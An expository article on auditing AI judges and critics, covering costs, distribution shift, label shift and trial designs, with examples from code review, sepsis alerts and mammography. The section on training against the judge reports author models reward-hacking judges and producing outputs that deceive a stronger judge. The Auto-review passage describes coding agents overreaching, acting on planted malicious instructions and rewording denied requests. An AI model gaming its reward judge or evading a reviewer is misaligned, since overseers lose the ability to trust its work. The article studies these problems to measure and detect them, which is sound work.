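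If the team is choosing among several critics or prompts, it can pick the most informative cases to label. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) describes a method for doing this. On a dataset of paraphrased sentences, the method needed 72% fewer labels than the best competing method to find a model within one point of the best model. This helps narrow the options, but the team still needs to test the chosen critic or prompt on separate cases.

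Every method needs some true labels. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied model judges that compare pairs of answers and tend to prefer elaborate ones. They show that no one can tell from the comparisons alone whether a judge favours longer answers unfairly or the longer answers are really better. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Ten or more trusted labels were enough to decide whether a standard correction would help, and in 6,000 simulated decisions this check never approved a harmful correction.

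### What the audit costs

Elasky and colleagues estimate the cost of each verdict, which ranged from about a tenth of a cent per task for the gpt-oss judge working alone to $1.55 for a full debate between Claude Opus models. These figures exclude the cost of the original solutions and of failed runs. They also include no price for labels, because automated tests and answer keys supplied them.

The migration team has no such tests. If a label takes the specialist four hours at $100 an hour, each label costs $400. A model judge at the Opus prices would cost $0.43 for a verdict alone and $0.76 for a critique and a verdict, or $1.19 for both versions of a case.

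| Audit with a model judge | Both verdicts | Labels on every case | Labels on changed verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 cases, for a 10-point lift | $184 | $62,000 | $12,400 |
| 626 cases, for a 5-point lift | $745 | $250,400 | $50,000 |

At these prices, judging another thousand migrations costs about as much as three labels. The team should run the model judge on as many migrations as it can find, and spend its money on labeling the changed verdicts and a random sample of the unchanged ones.

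When engineers are the judges, their verdicts account for much of the total time. At forty minutes per verdict, two verdicts on each of 155 migrations take about 207 hours. Labelling all the migrations would add 620 hours of the specialist's time, while labelling only the 31 whose verdicts changed would add 124. The total falls from 827 hours to 331, a factor of about 2.5, although the number of labels falls by a factor of five. Detecting a 5-point lift would take about 1,335 hours even if the specialist labelled only the changed verdicts, and by then the coding model might have changed.

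## When deployment cases differ from the audited ones

An audit result applies to the migrations the team sampled and to the coding model, critic and engineers it had at the time. Depending on what changes later, most of that result may still be usable, or almost none of it.

| Change | Example | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | The coding model gets more of the large migrations | The average lift, even if the lift on each kind of migration is the same |
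| Share of wrong outputs | Faulty migrations fall from 26% to 2% | The gain in accuracy, and the balance of costs |
| Author model | The company installs a new version of the coding model | The error rates of both the engineer and the critic |
| Judge or assistant | The team replaces the critic or rewrites its prompt | The unaided score, the uptake and the lift |
| Training on the verdicts | The coding model earns a reward for each accepted migration | The error rates, which may get steadily worse |

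These changes often happen together. A new coding model may make fewer mistakes, make different ones, and lead the company to give it harder work. The team should still consider each change separately, because it can correct for some with arithmetic but needs new labels for the others.

### A new mix of cases

Suppose the critic raises the engineers' accuracy by 8 points on easy migrations and lowers it by 6 on hard ones, perhaps because engineers defer to it most when a migration is beyond their expertise. In the audit, 80% of the migrations were easy, so the lift was 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 points. If only 30% are easy after deployment, the lift is 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.8 points. Even if the engineers and the critic behave just as they did in the audit, the critic lowers overall accuracy when more than 57% of the migrations are hard.

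The team can correct for this by reweighting. Each audited migration gets a weight equal to its kind's share in deployment divided by its share in the audit, which is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for an easy one and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for a hard one. The weighted average gives the right lift for the new mix, but it depends heavily on a few hard cases. The *effective sample size* measures how much precision the weighting costs:

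$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

With 200 labels, 160 easy and 40 hard, the weights add up to 200 and their squares to 512.5. The effective sample is 200²/512.5, or about 78. By the earlier calculation for paired verdicts, 78 cases are enough to detect a 10-point lift only if the critic changes no more than about a tenth of the verdicts. Labelling another 100 hard migrations would raise the effective sample to about 246, because the weights would be much more even.

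Reweighting requires that every kind of migration in deployment also appear in the audit, and that the lift on each kind be the same as before. In a *covariate shift*, the cases change but the relation between a case and its correct label doesn't. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that under covariate shift, exact weights recover the result for the new cases if every kind of new case also appears among the old ones.

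Afrin and Shihab also show how badly weighting can fail in practice. They studied the calibration of model judges' stated probabilities by fitting a correction on one kind of task and applying it to another, using thirteen judges and eight kinds of task that included school mathematics, code and summaries. They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, so lower is better. On a constructed shift that weighting ought to fix, weighting reduced the score from 0.324 to 0.256, matching the score with perfect weights. On the real changes of task, the score was 0.362 both with and without weighting.

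The old tasks didn't resemble the new ones. A classifier could typically separate their texts perfectly, so no old case could substitute for a new one. The effective sample size was still 23.9 out of a possible 24, because the old cases all looked about equally unlike the new ones and so received nearly equal weights. A large effective sample therefore doesn't show that the old cases are relevant, though a small one is a reason to worry.

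The migration team's original question involves a jump of this kind. No short Python function restructures stored customer data, so the team can't estimate results for migrations by reweighting its results for functions.

### A different share of wrong outputs

A change in how often the author model is wrong can alter the value of an assistant even if the assistant does exactly the same work. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, and the assistant raises the acceptance of right outputs by *a* points and lowers the acceptance of wrong ones by *b* points, accuracy changes by

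$$(1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

Elasky and colleagues report both figures for each pairing. One critique lowered the larger Qwen judge's acceptance of wrong programs by 35.0 points and raised its acceptance of right ones by 1.8. The Opus critic raised acceptance of right answers by 33.3 points and of wrong ones by 8.5. The table applies the formula to other shares of wrong outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy gain, larger Qwen pairing | Accuracy gain, Opus pairing |
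|---|---|---|
| 2% | +2.5 | +32.5 |
| 10% | +5.1 | +29.1 |
| 26% | +10.4 | +22.4 |
| 40% | +15.1 | +16.6 |
| 60% | +21.7 | +8.2 |

About 26% of the programs in the Qwen experiment were wrong, and at that error rate the critic produced the observed gain of 10.4 points. If a much better model had written the programs, the same critic would have added only 2.5 points. The Opus critic, by contrast, becomes more useful as errors become rarer, because it mainly stops the judge from rejecting good work.

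When one kind of error is more harmful than the other, the share of wrong answers can determine whether a critic helps or hurts. For example, if one false acceptance does as much harm as ten false rejections, the Opus critic reduces total harm only when fewer than about 28% of the answers are wrong, and nearly 40% were wrong in the experiment.

All of this assumes that *a* and *b* stay fixed while *e* changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the judge's behaviour depends only on whether an output is really right and is the same in both sets of cases. This is the usual assumption under *label shift*. It is reasonable when the team has deliberately added faulty migrations of every kind to the audit and wants to know the result at their natural rate.

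The assumption is much less safe when the coding model has improved. The obvious faults may disappear first, leaving those the critic was always likely to miss. Suppose 2% of migrations are faulty and the critic now lowers the acceptance of faulty ones by 10 points instead of 35. The gain in accuracy falls only from 2.5 points to 2.0, a change that could easily go unnoticed, but the critic now stops two extra faults per thousand migrations instead of seven.

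### A new author model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) contains the best direct test of whether error rates carry over between author models. Two judge models marked answers that two author models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to the same exam questions. The table gives Youden's J for each pair of judge and author.

| Judge | Subject | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
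|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, and chance could not easily explain the gap. The questions were identical, so the difference must come from how the two models answer them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this *transport failure*, to distinguish it from a change in the prompts. The judge's bias varies with the style or length of a model's answers, so the same score corresponds to a different level of quality when the model changes.

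Fiedler also shows what happens when a team measures a judge's error rates once and reuses them. The usual correction estimates the share of right answers as

$$\frac{\text{share accepted} + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

where specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology. Judged by Gemma 4 and corrected with shared error rates, it appeared to be 21.8 points *less* accurate, with an interval from −34 to −12. The uncorrected verdicts were also wrong, but by less, at −11.5 points. The more stable of two methods that used separate labels for each author model got the direction right, although it overstated the difference.

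In the mathematics results, J did not differ significantly between the two author models, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap between two models that were almost exactly equal. Similar error rates in a small sample are therefore weak grounds for reusing those rates.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers from older and weaker models, and then tested them on answers from newer and stronger models. On olympiad-style mathematics, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer models' answers in all nine combinations of three judges and three training methods.

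That drop may occur because the judge is out of date or because the newer answers are harder for any judge. Singh and colleagues also retrained each judge on the newer answers, which helps distinguish between these causes. Their training methods included supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge imitates good verdicts, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of good and bad verdicts.

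| Judge | Supervised: change on newer answers | Supervised: gain from retraining | Preference: change on newer answers | Preference: gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.1 | +0.3 | −5.5 | +7.0 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 | +4.3 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.9 | +1.1 | −3.2 | +4.4 |

With preference training, retraining on the newer answers more than made up the lost accuracy. With supervised fine-tuning, the two smaller judges stayed well below their old accuracy even after retraining, which suggests that the newer answers were harder to judge and that new training data alone wasn't enough. On the older answers, judges trained on the newer ones scored at most 3.3 points lower than a judge trained on the older ones.

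New questions lowered the judge's accuracy more than new authors did. Singh and colleagues tested the judge on fresh answers to questions from its training and on answers to questions it had never seen. It was less accurate on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points.

Something similar can happen to a team that only adjusts a prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. If the 15 belong to the 54, its agreement on the remaining 39 was only about 41%.

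An engineer, or a general-purpose model working from a prompt, hasn't been trained on one generation of answers and so may stay accurate for longer. But a new author model's style can still affect such a judge's verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap and very fast judge that returns probabilities and no text, on pairs of answers in several writing styles. When the two answers shared a style, JEV picked the better one 85.4% of the time. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, JEV's accuracy fell to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell from 91.8% to 90.1%. If a new coding model surrounds the same faults with longer explanations, a weak judge may miss more of them.

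### A new judge or assistant

Replacing the judge can remove most of a critic's benefit, as it did when Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen critic a stronger judge. Two judges that perform equally well on familiar work are not necessarily interchangeable. JEV and GPT-6 both scored 92.5% on a benchmark of ordinary preferences, but on a harder benchmark of objective correctness JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%.

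A new critic is still one of the easier changes to handle, because whether a migration is sound doesn't depend on who judges it. The team can keep its labels and collect only new verdicts, which cost very little if the judge is a model. But if the specialist labelled only the migrations whose verdicts changed, the team will need more labels, because the new critic will change the verdicts on some other migrations.

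### What the team can check without labels

After deployment, the team has plenty of unlabelled migrations. It can use them to look for signs of change, and sometimes to calculate an upper limit on the lift.

The team can check whether the mix of migrations has changed by training a classifier to tell audited migrations from recent ones. If it does no better than chance on cases it wasn't trained on, the mix probably hasn't changed much in the features it uses, though the new faults could still be different. If the classifier succeeds, the team should check which features it relies on. A shift from small migrations to large ones matters, but a new naming scheme for tables probably doesn't.

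The team can also track how often the critic changes the engineer's verdict, although this requires some verdicts without the critic. The lift can't exceed that share in either direction, so if the critic changes 3% of verdicts on recent migrations, the lift there is between −3 and +3 points. A sudden jump in the share, say from 20% to 35%, is a good reason to investigate.

A stable share is less informative, because it leaves out shared mistakes. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, JEV gave 2,332 of its verdicts with complete certainty. On all but two of these, JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong. They were both wrong on about fifty according to the supplied labels, though some of the labels are probably mistaken.

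The field of *unsupervised performance estimation*, described in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023), aims to estimate accuracy itself. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduces a simple method called *average thresholded confidence*. If a judge was right on 85% of the audited cases, the team finds the confidence level that 85% of those cases exceeded. If 80% of the new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy on them is 80%.

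This works only if the relation between confidence and correctness carries over to the deployment cases. Li and colleagues found that, on long answers without reference material, three judges agreed with human labels on 53.5–56% of the answers, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 0.91 to 0.96. Estimates based on agreement between judges similarly assume that the overlap in the judges' errors carries over.

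These failures are only partly due to poor methods. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data* proves that accuracy on new cases can't be estimated from unlabelled data without assumptions about the kind of shift. The same observations can fit one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift.

For example, suppose the engineer from the earlier invented sample still accepts 95% of sound migrations, but the overall acceptance rate rises from 86% to 90%.

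| Explanation | Share of migrations that are faulty | Faulty ones the engineer accepts | Acceptance rate | Faulty migrations that go live, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the audit | 20% | 50% | 86% | 100 |
| The coding model has improved | 11% | 50% | 90% | 56 |
| The faults are harder to spot | 20% | 70% | 90% | 140 |

Without labels, the last two rows look the same, even though the danger has almost halved in one and grown by 40% in the other. Labeling a few dozen accepted migrations would start to distinguish them.

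Afrin and Shihab found that a few labels from the new task can help more than a correction that uses none. With 16 labels, a simple adjustment of the judges' confidence lowered the average Brier score by 0.171, though it raised the score in 9% of transfers. A popular label-free correction for label shift raised the average score and did harm in about half of the transfers. The unadjusted judges averaged 0.414, so the 16 labels brought them only slightly below the 0.25 that a judge would score by always answering 0.5. Most of these judges were small models, and the main benefit was probably to stop the team from believing their confident answers. The adjustment also changes no verdicts when the judge accepts anything above 0.5.

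Li and colleagues used local labels to decide when to accept JEV's verdict and when to pass the case to a stronger judge. They first chose confidence thresholds on 96 labelled pairs, two thirds of them from the easier benchmark. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, the chosen threshold gained 0.8 points over GPT-5.6 alone on new pairs from the easier benchmark but lost 4.8 points on the harder one. They then used a more cautious rule with 100 labels from each of two new kinds of work. On 570 further pairs, JEV and GPT-6 together matched GPT-6 alone at 90.2% accuracy, but the rule sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. The labels therefore protected accuracy mainly by showing that JEV wasn't good enough for most of the work.

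### Training against the judge

The changes described so far don't depend on the judge. When verdicts serve as rewards, however, training pushes the author model toward whatever the judge accepts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise averages out over many outputs, but an author model can raise its score just as well by exploiting the bias as by doing better work.

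In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how often judges accepted wrong answers as author models trained against them. Wang trained two small author models on school mathematics, using rewards from a fixed judge model that saw each problem and solution but no answer key. Across 12 pairings of author and judge, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers at first, and between 47% and 99% late in training. The author models' accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four points in any pairing, and it fell with the weaker judges. In one pairing, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every solution.

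The larger author model gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for answers that were actually correct, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is weaker evidence about those judges.

Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to hold up better, but even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end. The acceptance rate for wrong answers also rose early. In the average run, it had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% after 13 to 49 training steps, depending on the pairing. At 64 answers per step, that is roughly 800 to 3,200 graded answers.

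These results bear on the earlier disagreement about how much false acceptances matter in training. In the model by Rad and colleagues, a judge's errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. All of Wang's judges started with a positive J, between about 0.24 and 0.64, yet training produced no detectable improvement in accuracy. The runs were short and the author models tiny, but this result would be expected if the judges' errors follow a pattern that the author model can learn. In that case, J measured before training is a poor guide to how useful the verdicts will be as rewards.

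Scores on a fixed test set have the same weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger model and found that their agreement with it on a fixed test didn't accurately reflect how well they worked as a source of rewards. When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, models trained on their rewards kept getting higher scores from those judges while their scores from the stronger model began to fall.

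*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses that divergence to monitor training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same outputs. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the author model is exploiting the training judge, because a judge that was too generous by a constant amount would leave the gap between the scores unchanged.

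This can miss the worst case. When Liu, Yu and colleagues used judges that did reason first, the author models also scored very well with the stronger model, but with outputs that deceived it, so the two curves would have risen together. Only labels from a source other than the model judges, such as a specialist with a copy of the database, could have exposed the deception.

The judges in both training experiments had no assistant, and Elasky and colleagues tested verdicts without training a model on them. During training, an assistant might make a judge harder to exploit, or the author model might learn to exploit both the judge and the assistant. An audit of outputs produced without such training can't determine which would happen.

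### When fresh labels are unavoidable

An audit produces labels and verdicts, and a change can make one useless while leaving the other intact.

| Change | Old labels | Old verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of kinds that the audit covered | Reuse with weights | Reuse with weights |
| Different share of wrong outputs, same kinds of fault | Reuse | Reuse, with separate rates for sound and faulty cases |
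| New judge or assistant | Reuse | Collect again |
| New author model | Collect again | Collect again |
| Kind of work that the audit didn't cover | Collect again | Collect again |
| Author model trained on the verdicts | Collect again as training proceeds | Collect again as training proceeds |

For the case in the first row, reweighting is sufficient if the effective sample is still large enough to detect the lift the team cares about. If it isn't, the team needs more labels only for the kinds of migration that have become more common.

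When the author model changes, a team may want to test whether the old figures still hold before running a new audit. *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes a test that uses labelled outputs from the new model to check whether the quality predicted from the judge's scores is right on average. If it isn't, the team must refit the prediction or stop quoting absolute levels of quality. Passing the test on a few dozen labels rules out only large errors. Afrin and Shihab devised a stricter calibration test that almost never raises a false alarm. With 1,024 labels from the new task, it detected only 13% of the failures, and passing it still didn't show that the judge was reliable.

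It is usually better to use the labels to measure the lift again. With a model judge, this may take only a few dozen labels if the specialist labels the verdicts that the assistant changed and a small random sample of the others.

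## Trial runs beside the existing process

In an audit, the engineers know they are taking a test, and no customer loses data if they get a migration wrong. They may read the critic's notes more carefully than they would on a busy afternoon. To find out how they use the critic in daily work, the team has to try it on live migrations, and it can choose how many real decisions a bad critic could affect during the trial.

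| Trial | What happens to a live migration | What the team learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The critic writes notes that no engineer sees | The critic's accuracy, speed and cost on current work | How engineers respond to the notes |
| Staged release | Engineers see the notes on a small, low-risk share of migrations | Practical problems in daily use | Whether the critic caused any change in results |
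| Randomised comparison | Chance decides whether the engineer sees the notes | The lift in daily use | Rare failures, unless the trial is very large |

### Running the critic in the background

In a *shadow run*, the critic reads every live migration, the software hides its notes from the engineer, and the engineer decides as before. Suppose the critic shadows 500 migrations and disagrees with the engineer on 60. The specialist labels those 60 and finds that the critic was right on 35 and the engineer on 25. The critic is two percentage points more accurate than the engineer across the 500 migrations. Labeling the other 440 wouldn't change that difference, because the critic and the engineer agreed on them.

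The team still doesn't know whether the notes would improve the engineers' verdicts, or by how much. The engineers would have gained 7 points if they had seen the notes, taken all the good advice and ignored all the bad, and lost 5 if they had done the opposite. Even this range assumes that the notes never change a verdict on which the engineer and the critic agree.

A shadow run is better at ruling a critic out. If the critic had been right on only 3 of the 60, its verdicts could do little to help the engineers and could mislead them on the other 57. The team would also learn how long the critic takes on a large migration, how often it crashes, and how many false alarms the engineers would have to read each week.

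A team can run a similar test on old decisions. Before OpenAI began using Auto-review, its agent for approving a coding agent's riskier actions, Trębacz and colleagues ran it on logged requests that users had approved in March 2026. It approved 99.1% of them, so it would rarely have interrupted users' work. But scoring a trial run against existing decisions assumes those decisions were correct, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands without fully understanding them. Auto-review may have been right to reject some of the remaining 0.9%, and both it and the users may have been wrong to approve some of the others.

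Ordinary logs also contain few dangerous requests, so Trębacz and colleagues added synthetic ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which the coding agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings, and 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions planted in material the agent had read. They don't report how many of these actions a human user would have stopped, a comparison a company needs if auto-review is to replace the user.

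A shadow run also can't show how the author model responds to denials, because they have no effect during the run. When Auto-review denies a request in live use, the coding agent finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. It could also keep rewording the request until Auto-review approves it, so OpenAI stops the agent after repeated denials.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals call the same design a *silent trial*. The software makes predictions about current patients, the clinicians don't see the predictions, and researchers later compare them with what happened. Running the software on live records can expose faults that are hidden in archived ones. For instance, an archived blood test may list the time a nurse took the sample, although the result reached the computer hours later.

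Keeping the predictions hidden also makes them easier to score. Once clinicians act on a warning, they may prevent the illness it predicted, and a useful warning then looks like a false alarm.

Independent checks matter because a developer's figures may not carry over to another hospital. Many American hospitals adopted a tool from Epic, a medical records company, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, looked back at its scores for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The tool ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 63% of the time. The developer had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would give 50%. Differences in how the developer and the researchers defined sepsis may explain part of the gap.

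At the alert level used in the study, the tool flagged 18% of hospital stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the tool flagged only 183 (about 7%) whom clinicians hadn't promptly given antibiotics. That is roughly the most patients the alerts could have helped, even if clinicians had acted on every alert.

### Staged release at Meta

In a staged release, the assistant affects only a few decisions at first, preferably low-risk ones. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example, a system called RADAR that approves some code changes with no human review. RADAR therefore replaces the judge instead of assisting one, but its controls would also suit an assistant.

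A model first estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. Among changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. The limit is the safest 20% for most AI tools and the safest 50% for tools with a good record. A second model then reads the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher.

Some of the AI-written changes come from prepared instructions for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. Each set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reversals, and is capped at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. After approval there is a delay during which a person can still reject the change. Human-written changes can go through an intermediate stage, in which the author ships the change at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards.

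The migration team could copy much of this by starting with migrations that only add an empty column, where a mistake is easy to undo.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 into use. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and incidents were a fiftieth as common. But RADAR takes only changes that already look safe, which would probably have caused fewer incidents under human review too. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random and that their comparison isn't a causal estimate.

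They also conclude that widening one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% didn't harm safety. The published figures can't support this, because they combine incidents from the whole rollout and give no separate rates for before and after. The approval rate is 60.31% after the change, with no earlier figure beside it. (The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible for a reduction. Human review may have taken several times as long.)

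Meta could get a much better answer by sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and comparing incidents between the two groups.

Even without such a comparison, a staged release can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tried an early AI assistant for its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda found some improvements in care, but also saw that the assistant had to intervene at key decisions without causing *alert fatigue*, in which people ignore warnings because there are too many. A shadow run could not have shown whether clinicians were still reading the alerts, only how many there were.

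### Mammography software before the large studies

American radiology took *computer-aided detection* almost directly from laboratory tests to mass use. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, a breast X-ray, for a radiologist to consider. The FDA approved it in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that less than 5% of American screening mammograms involved the software in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software cost more than $400 million a year.

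The early evidence came mostly from selected sets of mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, for example, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had originally missed. With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 cases, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of healthy women for further tests, up from 16.9%.

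That is about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. But a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, compared with about five in a thousand in ordinary screening. If the detection and false-recall rates were the same in ordinary screening, there would be about 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found.

Large studies of ordinary practice came later. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes an observational study by Fenton and colleagues, covering 1998 to 2002, that linked the software to lower overall accuracy. At the seven of 43 facilities that adopted it, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies became almost 20% more common. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers after adoption, chance could explain the rise. Fenton and colleagues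 estimated about 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer detected, fairly close to the rough figure from the laboratory test.

Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
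| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the result, so inexperience doesn't explain it. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. Only 12% of its mammograms were read without the software, and at the average cancer rate those would include about 230 cancers. The radiologists also often worked with and without the software at different sites.

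Such harm has a plausible explanation, though. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that radiologists were less likely to call some visible lesions abnormal when the software had not marked them. A shadow run would have shown the thousands of false marks for each useful one, but not that a missing mark could reassure a radiologist.

### The Swedish screening trial

Women and radiologists in these studies weren't randomly assigned to use the software, so some unmeasured difference could explain the results. Randomisation removes that problem, but a trial also has to make the right comparison. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one radiologist with the software could match two without it. That comparison is useful where two readers are standard, but it doesn't measure how much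 the software helps a single reader.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Swedish trial of newer AI software. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, again by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

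The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last screening. Following every woman avoids the mistake of checking only flagged cases.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
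| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval was just under that limit, so the AI passed. The trial doesn't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers. The AI did significantly increase the share of cancers caught at screening, and radiologists had less reading to do.

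That increase is easy to misread because screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards. I calculated these differences using the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The rates give about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the percentages then imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might safely have been left until the next screening, or might never have caused harm.

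This is still far better evidence than the earlier software had when it spread. But it applies to the whole procedure, so it can't separate the benefit of marking suspicious areas from the effect of choosing the number of readers. The trial was also slow, with recruitment ending in December 2022 and these results appearing in January 2026. A coding model would have had several successors by then.

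### Letting chance decide who sees the notes

The migration team can get an answer sooner because its specialist can label a migration in an afternoon. As each migration arrives, the software randomly decides whether the engineer sees the critic's notes. The team can start with a small share of the migrations and increase it if nothing goes wrong.

Each migration now gets only one verdict, so the team needs more labelled migrations than if it judged each one with and without the assistant. By the earlier calculation, detecting an improvement from 75% to 85% accuracy takes about 250 labelled migrations in each group. The team also can't label only the migrations where the assistant changed the verdict, because it never sees what the other verdict would have been.

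The critic should still read the migrations in the unaided group, with its notes hidden from the engineers. The team can then measure how much the notes improve engineers' verdicts, if at all, both where the critic was right and where it was wrong. Engineers who review migrations with and without the notes may apply what they learn from the notes to their unaided reviews, so a team with enough engineers should keep each one in a single group.

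*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) shows how a live randomised trial can reveal that an AI tool slows reviewers down. The tool, used at Meta, reads a reviewer's comment on code and drafts the requested change. On 206 prepared examples, GPT-4o's draft exactly matched the engineer's change 59% of the time. In the live trial, in October and November 2024, code spent 5.5% longer in review and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at it. The reviewers were checking the drafts, which were meant for the engineers who had written the code.

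Meta withdrew the feature, collapsed the drafts on reviewers' screens, and ran a second trial. Reviewers in that trial spent 1.2% longer, which wasn't statistically significant. Maddila and colleagues call the new design safe, but the p-value of 0.66 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4% to +7%, so the slowdown could still be about as large as in the first trial.

Neither the prepared examples nor a shadow run could have revealed the slowdown, because in either case no reviewer would have had a draft to check. But the trials measured only time, so the first version might have been worth keeping if the slower reviewers also caught more bugs.

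### Assistance with default judgments

A team can also run a randomised trial with people in a realistic simulation before using the assistant on live decisions. A *default judgment* is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for such rulings in debt cases each year. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements and cites the passages behind each recommendation.

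The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real past cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers used the majority view of three trained annotators as the correct answer.

Assisted students were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for unaided students, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent about 13 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. The assisted students were more accurate than the assistant on six, but only by one to three points, which could be chance.

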